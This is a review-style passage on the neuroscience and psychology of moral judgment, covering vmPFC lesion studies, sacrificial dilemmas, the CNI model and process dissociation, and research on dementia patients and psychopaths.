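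The timing of the response also does not settle whether emotion comes before the verdict. The response came before participants saw the question, but by then they had read about the dilemma for most of a minute and could guess the question. Some had probably already made up their minds, so emotion may still have followed the verdict. The experiment does show that the patients' bodies responded differently during the task itself, which earlier studies had only assumed.

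### Harming relatives to save strangers

If the alarm responds to what people find upsetting, it should not require physical contact with the victim. Thomas, Croft and Tranel (2011), in *Harming Kin to Save Strangers*, tested this by including dilemmas in which the harm was indirect but the victim was a relative. In such a dilemma, a woman might have to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards her brother. By Greene's criteria this is impersonal, because she would only deflect an existing threat, yet most people would find it far worse than the ordinary switch case.

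Patients with vmPFC damage were again more likely than healthy people and other brain-damaged patients to choose the outcome that saved more lives, whether the harm was direct or indirect. This fits an explanation based on social emotion better than one based on physical violence. It also suggests that Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal acts, which he had called a "first cut", was only a rough guide to which dilemmas arouse emotion.

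The researchers also varied whether the participant or somebody else would have to commit the harm. All the groups were more willing to accept a harm when somebody else would commit it, but the vmPFC patients accepted more harms than the other groups in both versions. Their answers in Iowa therefore cannot have been only predictions of how they themselves would behave.

### How independent the results are

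Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, cite these four patient studies together and conclude that emotions appear to cause at least some moral judgments. The four studies had the same result, but they came from only two research groups, so they are weaker evidence of replication than four independent studies would be. Tranel co-wrote both Iowa papers, and Thomas and his colleagues recruited from the same registry as Koenigs, so some patients may have taken part in both studies. Elisabetta Làdavas and Giuseppe di Pellegrino co-wrote both Italian papers, whose samples may also overlap. The four studies included at least 14 different patients, six in Koenigs's sample and eight in Moretto's, and perhaps not many more.

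Twelve of these 14 patients, all eight of Moretto's and four of Koenigs's six, had suffered a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. In Moretto's patients, the damage extended beyond the vmPFC into the adjacent basal forebrain. Both research teams also drew on Greene's dilemmas, so any flaw in those dilemmas would affect both sets of results. The Iowa and Italian findings are best counted as one result and one independent replication, done in a different country with differently worded questions.

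Other kinds of patients provide some additional support. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites studies in which people with frontal head injuries, or with a dementia that damages the frontal lobes, also accepted more harm in high-conflict personal dilemmas. One of the larger studies, *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury* (Martins, Faísca and colleagues, 2012), compared 29 patients with 41 healthy people on 22 dilemmas. But head injuries and dementia usually damage more of the brain than a burst aneurysm does, so these patients are weaker evidence that the vmPFC in particular is responsible.

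## Whether a "utilitarian" answer shows utilitarian judgment, 2008 to 2025

Researchers called the vmPFC patients' unusual answers utilitarian, but people can approve of pushing one man to his death to save five for very different reasons. One person may dread killing him but decide that five deaths would be even worse, while another may not much care what happens to him. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons from a yes-or-no answer alone.

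If the patients are like the woman, they made a moral judgment that many philosophers would defend, even though they had lost much of their guilt and compassion. If they are like her neighbour, their answers may show only that the harm no longer troubled them.

### Which answers are utilitarian?

In 2008 the philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that many scenarios in the Iowa experiment did not offer a utilitarian answer. They asked five professional philosophers to classify the scenarios. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reports that the five found a choice between utilitarian and deontological options in only 45 percent of the impersonal scenarios and 48 percent of the personal ones, which works out at five of 11 and ten of 21. For example, a utilitarian and a deontologist would both refuse to abandon a baby for convenience.

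Koenigs and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by separately analysing the 13 high-conflict scenarios, on which the comparison groups disagreed. But such disagreement does not show what utilitarianism recommends. Only ten personal scenarios passed the philosophers' test, so at least three of the 13 failed it.

Even when a dilemma is well chosen, a person's answer does not show their motive. In *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave people a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Those who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on psychopathic traits, on readiness to manipulate others, and on a sense that life is meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro pointed out that if refusing the sacrifice is a moral error, as some researchers had treated it, then the people who make the fewest moral errors have traits that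 most of us would call immoral.

People with psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) say this is probably because such people care less about causing harm, rather than more about the five.

Kahane and his colleagues looked for signs of real utilitarian concern in four studies published in 2015. People who were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save others were more lenient about clear wrongdoing in business, donated less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to hold characteristic utilitarian views about helping distant strangers or making personal sacrifices.

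Kahane's group later developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, so that, for instance, a person ought to give up a leg to save a stranger's life. Instrumental harm is the view that it can be right to hurt an innocent person to help several others. A utilitarian accepts both. Willingness to sacrifice someone in a dilemma correlated with approval of instrumental harm, but not reliably with impartial beneficence. The first correlation is unsurprising, since the instrumental harm questions describe much the same choice as the dilemmas, so the lack of a reliable correlation with impartial beneficence is more informative. These results come from people without brain damage, and they do not show that any particular person who accepts a sacrifice is callous.

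### Process dissociation

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski tried to separate the motives behind utilitarian answers with process dissociation, a method borrowed from memory research. They added dilemmas in which the harm does no good overall, such as pushing the man off the bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise only dent a parked cart. Someone who cares about saving lives should accept the push that saves five people and refuse the one that saves a cart. Someone who cares only about the rule against killing should refuse both, and someone indifferent to the man might accept both.

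The method produces a utilitarian score, U, and a deontological score, D. U is a person's refusal rate for pointless harms minus her refusal rate for useful ones. If she refuses 90 percent of the pointless harms and 40 percent of the useful ones, U is .50. D is her refusal rate for useful harms divided by 1 − U, so in this example D is .40 ÷ .50, or .80.

Conway, Greene and two colleagues used these scores in 2018 to answer Kahane. They found that people with more antisocial traits had lower D scores but not higher U scores. If so, callousness and concern for the greater good can each lead people to accept sacrifices, and a correlation between callousness and accepting sacrifices does not show that the people who accept them lack that concern.

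Process dissociation has its own weakness, because all its dilemmas ask whether to do something harmful. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of dilemma measures, describes the possibility that some people refuse simply because they don't want to intervene. D does not separate this reluctance from respect for a moral rule.

### The CNI model

Gawronski and his colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and an I above .50 means that the person leans towards doing nothing. In a standard dilemma, where acting breaks a norm but does more good than harm, the model gives the probability that a person will accept the act as:

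P(action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

On a share C of occasions, the person's answer follows the consequences, so she accepts. On a share N of the remaining occasions, her answer follows the norm, so she refuses. On the rest, her answer depends on her general leaning, and she accepts on a share 1 − I of them.

Suppose Anna has C = .30, N = .30 and I = .50, while Ben has C = .10, N = .05 and I = .48. Anna accepts the harm with probability .30 + (.70 × .70 × .50), or .545. Ben's probability is .10 + (.90 × .95 × .52), which is also about .545. They accept the harm about equally often, although Ben's answers depend much less than Anna's on both the lives saved and the rule against killing.

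To tell Anna and Ben apart, the researchers write four versions of each story. In one story, the participant is the director of a hospital, and a foreign student there has a contagious virus. In two versions, the only medicine that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless the director lets her go home for treatment, which could spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only severe stomach cramps in the other.

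| Possible action | Moral norm | Consequences | Anna acts | Ben acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the student the fatal medicine to stop a deadly virus | Against | In favour | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Give her the fatal medicine to stop stomach cramps | Against | Against | 24.5% | 44.5% |
| Send her home to save her, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | In favour | In favour | 75.5% | 59.0% |
| Send her home to save her, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | In favour | Against | 45.5% | 49.0% |

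When the virus changes from deadly to mild, Anna's willingness to give the medicine falls by 30 percentage points and Ben's by 10, so their C scores are .30 and .10. N compares actions the norm forbids with actions it requires. Where the consequences count against acting, Anna is 21 percentage points more likely to send the student home than to give her the medicine, and Ben is 4.5 points more likely. Dividing these differences by 1 − C gives N scores of .30 for Anna and .05 for Ben.

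### What the scores suggest

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. Their results support much of Kahane's suspicion. People who approved of instrumental harm were considerably less sensitive to norms (correlation −.44) but not reliably more sensitive to consequences. People with more psychopathic traits were also less sensitive to norms and, if anything, slightly less sensitive to consequences.

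Gawronski and Ng still reject Kahane's view that impartial concern is unrelated to dilemma answers, because people high in impartial beneficence had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (−.14). This is weak evidence, since the correlation is small and a readiness to act is not the same as concern for the greater number. A utilitarian influence should have appeared in C, but impartial beneficence had no reliable relation to it.

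In four studies, people who felt more concern for others in distress had higher N scores, but their C and I scores did not reliably differ from other people's. Happy moods made students less sensitive to norms, while sadness and anger had no clear effect. These findings fit a modest version of the causal claim, that feeling affects how closely people's verdicts follow norms about harm.

These findings fit less well with dual-process theory, which attributes refusals to an emotional reaction and acceptance to reasoning. People who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to consequences (.08), as the theory predicts, but also slightly more sensitive to norms (.12). Reflection therefore seems to support both kinds of answer.

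The model also helps explain why it matters whether researchers ask "Is it acceptable?" or "Would you do it?". When people said what they would do, they were less sensitive to norms than when they judged what was acceptable (−.15), but had a stronger preference for inaction (.22). In the footbridge case, the first difference makes people readier to push and the second makes them less ready. The two effects can cancel out, so similar rates of acceptance do not show that the two questions measure the same thing. But in the experiment that put both questions to 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits chose the sacrifice more often and did not judge it more acceptable.

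People may also act differently from how they say they would. In an experiment that Dries Bostyn and colleagues published in 2018, participants faced two cages wired to a shock machine. The researchers told them that five mice in one cage would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. Sixteen percent did not press the button, while 34 percent of people who read about the same choice said they would not press it. The participants' earlier answers to written dilemmas and personality questions did not predict whether they pressed it.

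### Objections to the model

The model estimates all three scores partly from odd answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. Ben, for example, would kill the student to spare other people stomach cramps 44.5 percent of the time. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, call such answers "perverse" and object that the design requires a substantial number of them. Some may come from participants who misread the story or disagree about what it involves.

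Gawronski and Ng reply that using the label means treating researchers' moral opinions as better than the participants'. A person who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it may prefer to do nothing even when the norm and the consequences both favour acting. But they accept that the model could not estimate I reliably if everybody answered purely by consequences and norms. I is already the least reliable score. When people retook the test a month later, their I scores correlated at .41, compared with .81 for C and .84 for N.

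Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, object to the order of the terms in the formula, in which norms count only when consequences have not already settled the answer. They argue that someone who considered the two in turn would never feel torn between them. They instead calculate C and N separately, as average differences between the four versions. Anna's N would fall from .30 to .21 and Ben's from .05 to .045, so Anna would still be more sensitive to norms. When they reanalysed the original CNI data this way, they reached almost the same statistical conclusions. Gawronski and Ng concede that the order is arbitrary, but report that their original results also held when they put norms first.

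The psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen raised a more basic objection in December 2025, in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. They argue that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from her answer only if they make three assumptions:

- Exclusivity: people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning. Nobody guesses, or asks what a person of good character would do.
- The prescriptive assumption: each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, so a utilitarian always accepts the sacrifice.
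- Infallibility: people never make mistakes when they apply their reasoning.

All three can fail in the hospital story. A director might refuse to kill the student because patients would then stop trusting hospitals and more of them would die. That is a utilitarian reason, but the researchers would score her answer as going against the consequences.

Quinlan and Cohen say that the CNI model keeps all these assumptions and only adds a third influence. If a strict utilitarian misreads one dilemma in five and gives the opposite of the answer she intended, her C score should still be 1, but the equations give C = .60, N = 0 and I = .50. Her mistakes therefore show up as weaker sensitivity to consequences.

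They prefer a single-process theory, in which people compare how much they value the two options, with some random variation, and choose the one that seems more valuable. On this theory, people are reluctant to push the man because they are biased towards inaction. Horror at pushing him could still cause that bias, so the theory does not rule out a role for emotion.

Gawronski and Ng had answered a related criticism in 2024. Critics had found that participants often disagreed with the researchers about which consequences and norms were at stake in a dilemma. Gawronski and Ng replied that C, N and I describe patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. A person's answers can conform to a rule she never considers. By this standard, .60 is a fair score for the careless utilitarian, because her answers followed the consequences less consistently.

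This reply defends the model as a description, but if C describes only a pattern of answers, a high C score does not show that somebody reasoned as a utilitarian or cared about the people she saved. Ng and colleagues tested whether the scores predict behaviour outside the dilemmas by asking people to guess 70 coin tosses and report how many they got right, which made it easy to lie. In one study, the best scorers won money for themselves, and in another, each correct guess earned ten cents for charity. People with higher N scores cheated less in both studies. The researchers had expected people concerned with the greater good to cheat more for charity, but those with higher C scores did not.

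## Rival explanations of the vmPFC patients' verdicts, 2007 to 2026

Greene thought that brain damage had weakened the vmPFC patients' emotional responses, so they relied on reasoning to decide. Other researchers thought the patients had lost something narrower, such as guilt and compassion, or something broader, such as the ability to value or imagine outcomes. All these explanations can be made to fit the patients' 2007 answers to moral dilemmas, so researchers looked for other tasks that might tell the explanations apart.

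### Losing compassion but keeping anger

In 2007 the neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza objected that vmPFC patients do not behave like unemotional reasoners. Like Koenigs and colleagues, they proposed that the damage removes prosocial feelings, such as guilt and compassion, but spares anger.

Their main evidence came from the Ultimatum Game. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, reported how vmPFC patients responded to offers from 22 proposers, each with $10 to divide. A player who cared only about money would accept even $1 rather than get nothing, but most people refuse offers of less than a third of the total, according to *The role of social cognition in decision making*. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. If vmPFC damage simply left people to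 decide by calculation, the patients should have refused less often.

Greene replied in the same journal that dual-process theory requires the patients to have lost only the emotion that makes people recoil from pushing, not every emotion. He added that a lack of compassion does not explain why the patients chose to save the five, a choice his theory attributes to reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza answered that moral feeling and reasoning normally work together, and that Greene was wrong to treat them as competitors.

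Both explanations are incomplete. Someone who has lost compassion should care less about the five people on the track as well as the man on the bridge, so Moll and de Oliveira-Souza need to explain why the patients still care about the five. Greene can say that counting lives requires no compassion, but he then has to explain why knowing the count would motivate anyone to push the man.

Other games played for money support the idea of a selective loss. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage* (2009) fitted six patients' choices to a model with one term for guilt, the dislike of getting more than someone else, and another for envy, the dislike of getting less. The patients gave away less money than other people and were less trustworthy, and in the fitted model guilt had unusually little influence on their choices. They still predicted other people's behaviour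 normally, so they had not simply misunderstood the games.

The evidence about anger is less secure. In a later Italian experiment, vmPFC patients refused more unfair offers than other people did, but only when they would receive the money afterwards. When the cash lay in front of them, they accepted as often as other people. If anger alone had caused the refusals, seeing the cash should not have mattered so much. The patients may instead have had trouble appreciating the value of money they could not see.

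### Excusing failed attempts

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, used stories to test how vmPFC patients judge intentions. The patients judged failed attempts to harm, such as serving sugar in the belief that it was poison, more permissible than the comparison groups did. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, list a similar result from eight patients with damage limited to the prefrontal cortex.

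Young and colleagues had predicted this from evidence that vmPFC patients react emotionally to actual events but much less to things they have to infer. A death is an event, but a reader has to infer an intention to kill from what the character believes. If that inference arouses little feeling, the patients may judge these stories mainly by the fact that nobody died.

This result complicates Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's explanation, because one might expect people who anger easily to condemn a would-be poisoner more harshly, not less. Perhaps the patients get angry mainly on their own behalf. According to MIT News, Young planned to study how they react when they are the intended victims.

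Giving little weight to intentions could also explain some of the dilemma answers. A person who pushes the man off the footbridge intends to use his body to stop the trolley, and someone who disregards that intention would only compare one death with five. However, the Iowa patients were also more willing than other people to harm a relative indirectly, where the death would be a side effect. Weakened emotion explains both results, so the patients' neglect of intentions is probably another effect of the emotional loss rather than a rival explanation.

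### Imagining and valuing outcomes

The patients might also accept the killing because they cannot picture it vividly enough to be put off. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the 50 Iowa scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus. People need this region, deep in the temporal lobes, to recall past events in detail and imagine scenes. If poor imagery were enough to make people accept sacrifices, these men should have answered like the vmPFC patients.

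They did the opposite, accepting 33.8 percent of the high-conflict sacrifices, compared with 65.0 percent for 11 healthy men and 70.5 percent for the vmPFC patients of 2007. Their answers to the other scenarios did not reliably differ from the healthy men's. Afterwards, most of them said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anyone and had not pictured the high-conflict scenes in special detail. The healthy men typically said they had felt the horror of killing, imagined the scene vividly, and then thought about the lives they would save.

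McCormick and colleagues conclude that healthy people overcome their first reaction by picturing a future in which several people survive. Men with hippocampal damage still have that reaction but cannot easily picture the future, so they refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. On this account, vmPFC patients have lost much of both the reaction and the ability to picture the future, so they can judge only by how many people would survive.

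McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, review evidence that vmPFC patients can describe a single remembered moment as fully as other people, but struggle to recount how a longer event unfolded. Such a patient might be able to picture the push but not what would follow, such as the inquest, the victim's family or years of guilt.

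The hippocampal patients' answers are good evidence that poor imagery alone does not produce utilitarian responses, but weaker evidence that strong emotion produced the refusals, because the men's skin conductance was higher than the healthy men's for every kind of scenario, including non-moral ones such as a choice between routes for a turnip harvester. In another 2016 study, Carl Craver and colleagues found no tendency to refuse sacrifices among amnesic patients whose damage extended beyond the hippocampus. Craver's team asked what was morally acceptable, whereas McCormick and colleagues asked "Would you". The healthy men in McCormick's study accepted nearly as many sacrifices as the vmPFC patients in Iowa, so comparing patients from those two experiments directly is risky.

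Other researchers think the vmPFC has a more general role in valuing options. In 2014 Amitai Shenhav and Greene scanned people as they judged which option in a dilemma felt worse, which would have better results, or which was more acceptable overall. The vmPFC was especially active during the overall judgments. Shenhav and Greene concluded that it combines an emotional assessment of the act with an assessment of its results. If so, patients with vmPFC damage might still feel some emotion about the act, but it would have little influence on their verdicts.

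Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, considered the region's function still poorly specified and argued that it helps to regulate emotion. This explanation fits the Ultimatum Game, where Koenigs and Tranel also attributed the patients' refusals to poor emotion regulation, but it fits the dilemmas badly. Patients who could not control their horror at pushing the man should refuse to push him more often than other people do.

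### A wider impairment

Daryl Cameron, Tranel and colleagues reported in 2018 that vmPFC patients also have trouble with much simpler moral judgments. In their task, participants see two words, one after the other, and have to ignore the first and say whether the second names something morally wrong. If "murder" comes just before "baking", people sometimes call baking wrong because they are still reacting to "murder". The researchers used a statistical model to separate this spontaneous reaction from deliberate judgment of the second word.

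The patients scored lower than both comparison groups on spontaneous and deliberate moral judgment. Unpleasant words with no moral content affected them about as much as they did other people, so their weak reaction to words like "murder" was not part of a general insensitivity to unpleasant things.

The low score for deliberate judgment is more surprising, because the other explanations assume that vmPFC patients still know the ordinary moral rules. EVR did well in Kohlberg's interview, and the six Iowa patients refused every low-conflict harm. Perhaps the patients know the rules but apply them less reliably when reacting to single words. Lapses of attention could also have lowered their scores. The result counts against the idea that the damage affects only difficult dilemmas, but it does not show that the patients had lost their moral knowledge.

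### Damage in childhood

All these patients had learned right from wrong before their injuries. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy. One, a woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both recovered well and scored normally on intelligence tests, but they grew up to lie and steal, showed little guilt, and did not learn from punishment.

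Unlike EVR, these two patients also did badly in Kohlberg's interview. They reasoned about moral problems mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do. The most likely explanation is that EVR kept a way of reasoning he had already learned, while they never fully acquired it.

Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested this difference in 2014 by comparing people who suffered vmPFC damage during development with people who suffered it as adults. Those with early damage were more willing than other people to endorse breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those with adult damage rejected such acts at a normal rate. The early group's verdicts were not utilitarian, since the harm benefited only the person doing it. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in people with psychopathy.

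A few other cases support the same conclusion. Marazziti and colleagues report that damage to the vmPFC and neighbouring areas before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a 14-year-old boy whose left vmPFC had been malformed from birth. He was aggressive, manipulative and callous. The malformation affected only one side, so his case also suggests that early damage can have serious effects without being extensive.

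These cases are some of the best evidence for the developmental claim, because damage to the same region has worse effects on moral judgment when it comes early. But they are rare, and doctors are more likely to study a child with a brain injury if he behaves badly. They also don't show that a lack of emotion impaired the children's moral judgment. The vmPFC also helps people learn from reward and punishment, and a child who cannot learn from a scolding may miss many moral lessons even if he is fond of the people he hurts.

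### Helping, learning and choosing to empathize

Most early lesion studies had fewer than ten vmPFC patients. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues recruited 25, along with 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 percent of their full strength and earn two to ten. The credits earned money for the participant on half the trials and for an anonymous stranger on the other half.

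The vmPFC patients earned about 27 percent fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people and about 24 percent fewer than the other patients. They chose to work for the stranger less often and squeezed less hard when they did. They earned about as much for themselves as the other groups, so general apathy or weakness cannot explain the difference.

Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, and damage farther to the side with relatively more. Researchers who treat the vmPFC as a single region may therefore be averaging opposite effects, which might explain some of the conflicting results in smaller groups.

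*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, tested learning in 28 vmPFC patients. The group's samples may overlap. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one that earned points 75 percent of the time and one that earned them 25 percent of the time. Depending on the round, the points became money for the participant, became money for a stranger, or benefited nobody. When they played for the stranger, the vmPFC patients picked the better symbol 57 percent of the time, which was not reliably above chance. They did better when nobody benefited, so they could learn this kind of task.

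Moll and de Oliveira-Souza could explain this by a lack of concern for the stranger. But the vmPFC patients, unlike the healthy participants, learned no better when playing for their own money than when playing for nobody. A loss of prosocial feeling does not explain this result, so the damage probably also affects how they value rewards in general.

The vmPFC patients in this experiment rated their own empathy about as highly as the comparison groups rated theirs. They may have overestimated it, or they may have been willing to empathize but bad at it. Scheffer and colleagues tested willingness directly in September 2026. Before each of 40 photographs of child refugees, 13 vmPFC patients, 13 patients with other brain damage and 16 healthy people chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance.

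The vmPFC patients chose feelings 47 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the other patients and 37 percent for the healthy people. In a second task, they could report either how a picture made them feel or how another person would feel about it. They chose to report the other person's feelings 33 percent of the time, again about as often as the comparison groups. Scheffer and colleagues had expected the vmPFC patients to avoid empathy but found no evidence that they did. However, the groups were so small that the study could detect only fairly large differences.

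The experiment measured whether patients chose to empathize, but not how well they did so. A patient could choose to focus on a refugee's feelings and then misread them, or identify them correctly and remain unmoved. Scheffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vmPFC patients had difficulty recognising fear and disgust in faces. They also describe an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing the Ultimatum Game. Other participants gave more money to partners they believed were suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. Patients might therefore be willing to empathize in a laboratory without becoming kinder to someone in distress.

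### Evidence from dementia

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the vmPFC and other frontal and temporal areas, and usually begins with changes in personality and conduct. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 23 people with this dementia to 20 people with Alzheimer's disease. On each of 82 trials, participants chose between more electric shocks for more money and fewer shocks for less money. The money was always for them, but the shocks were sometimes for them and sometimes for another person.

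The researchers estimated each person's aversion to harm, κ, from the formula

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more the person values the option with more shocks. Suppose five extra shocks bring an extra $10. For someone with κ = .5, ΔV = 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so she takes the money. For someone with κ = .8, ΔV = 2 − 4 = −2, so she refuses.

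After adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability, harm aversion (κ) was .33 lower in the frontotemporal group when the shocks would go to another person and .32 lower when they would go to the participant. Participants who were less averse to hurting others tended to have a thinner right vmPFC, and people who knew them well described them as more callous and more inclined to break rules, though not more aggressive.

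This task comes closer to testing concern for a victim than a sacrificial dilemma does, because only the person who chooses the shocks benefits from them. But the group's low aversion to being shocked themselves suggests that they may have been less sensitive to bad outcomes in general. Participants also knew that the shocks were hypothetical. The experiment had no healthy control group, so it shows only a difference between two kinds of dementia.

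Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of moral decision-making in neurodegenerative disease and concluded that people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia have a consistent utilitarian bias. The studies they list are less consistent. In one, 26 patients made normal choices in dilemmas, but 61.5 percent reported feeling "extremely good" after high-conflict decisions. In another, 13 patients gave more utilitarian answers even to low-conflict dilemmas, unlike the Iowa patients.

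The review also includes two small studies in which the patients' utilitarian answers do not look callous. In one, seven patients gave reasons based mainly on kindness, altruism and following rules, and reported more positive than negative emotions. The other describes Mr U, a 58-year-old man in the early stages of the disease who had become less empathetic and worse at recognising emotions, yet argued for utilitarian choices on impartial and altruistic grounds. If his reasons were sincere, he still cared about other people's welfare even though he no longer readily shared their feelings.

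## Retests of psychopaths' moral judgment, 2010 to 2022

Most of the vmPFC and dementia patients had learned right from wrong before they lost some of their emotions, so psychopaths are a better test of what happens when some emotions are weak from early in life. But the best-known evidence about their moral judgment came from Blair's 1995 experiment, in which ten psychopaths did not separate moral from conventional rules. Later researchers tested larger and more varied groups and mostly found smaller differences than Blair had.

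### Removing the reason to exaggerate

Blair's psychopaths may have known which rules depended on authority but condemned every act to seem reformed, which carried no penalty. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) used a forced choice to prevent this. In the study, 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy sorted a list of misdeeds after being told that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. An inmate who put talking in class in that half had to leave out something like hitting, so he gained nothing by exaggerating. Sorting at random would get about half of the acts right.

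The prisoners' total PCL-R scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but their IQ and some of the separate facets of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do know.

The facet results are less favourable to psychopaths than the result for the total score. According to Levy, prisoners who scored higher on the affective facet, which covers shallow emotion and lack of remorse and empathy, did worse on the task. A deficit should be linked to this facet if moral knowledge depends on feeling.

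The facet results are inconsistent across studies. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders that used a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's theory. Men with higher scores on the affective facet appealed to advanced moral principles more often, while those with higher scores on the other three facets did so less often.

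### Knowing a rule and accepting it

Levy mainly objects that the forced choice changed the question. Blair had asked the men whether an act would be wrong, but Aharoni and his co-authors, as Levy reads them, asked which acts most people would consider wrong regardless of the rules. A man could answer that correctly by noticing how others use moral words. Levy adds that the researchers made the task easier by saying how many acts belonged in each category. In his view, intelligent prisoners worked out the pattern, while the others had to rely on their own judgment, which their lack of feeling had impaired.

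This objection explains the role of IQ and the poor performance of men with high affective scores. But it also makes it harder to test whether psychopaths lack moral knowledge, since they could have learned almost any correct answer by observing other people. Levy does predict that if researchers ask the right questions and remove the incentive to impress, psychopaths should deny that some moral rules are binding on them.

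In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people report how much weight they give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong, which gives some evidence about what psychopaths personally accept. Aharoni and two colleagues gave it to 222 male prisoners in 2011, and Marshall and colleagues report that the more psychopathic men were less concerned about harm and fairness. A psychopathic prisoner might therefore know that other people condemn hitting because it hurts someone, but give that reason little weight himself.

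In a 2014 follow-up, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl examined the difference between what inmates endorse and what they know society prescribes. Gawronski and Ng describe an online study of American adults that applied the same distinction to moral dilemmas. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people misunderstand what society expects, psychopathy should be related equally to both sets of answers. If they understand what society expects but have different standards, psychopathy should be related mainly to the personal answers. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right.

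### Dilemmas in prisons and hospitals

Sacrificial dilemmas avoid part of Levy's objection, because people disagree about them and there is no standard answer to copy. Greene's theory also clearly predicts that psychopaths, like the vmPFC patients, will accept personal harms more often than other people do.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested moral judgment in the Netherlands with 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Everyone answered seven impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas from the set used in the Iowa experiment. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their answers did not reliably differ on either type of dilemma. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose reliably in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.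 The psychopaths' emotional responses therefore seemed blunted, although their answers to the dilemmas were ordinary.

The researchers concluded that normal social emotion is not necessary for judging these dilemmas, but conceded that psychopaths might retain enough emotion, or the right kind, to produce the usual answers. The second half of the title goes beyond the experiment, which did not measure whether the men cared about right and wrong.

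The experiment included only 14 psychopaths, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, around 0.9 standard deviations. Its detailed results are also consistent with a smaller difference. The psychopaths accepted the act more often than the comparison groups in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, and in four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points.

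Cima and colleagues also cite a brain imaging study by Andrea Glenn and others of psychopaths who were not in prison. They gave much the same answers as other people, but showed less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and more in a frontal area used for deliberate reasoning. They may have reached the usual judgments through a different mental process, though a difference in brain activity does not show what they were thinking.

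Michael Koenigs, who had led the Iowa experiment, got a different result in 2012 from 48 male prisoners. He and his colleagues divided the psychopaths among them into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups. Many researchers think psychopaths with low anxiety have the basic emotional deficit, while those with high anxiety have become antisocial for other reasons. Both groups accepted more impersonal harms than other prisoners did, but only the low-anxiety group accepted more personal harms.

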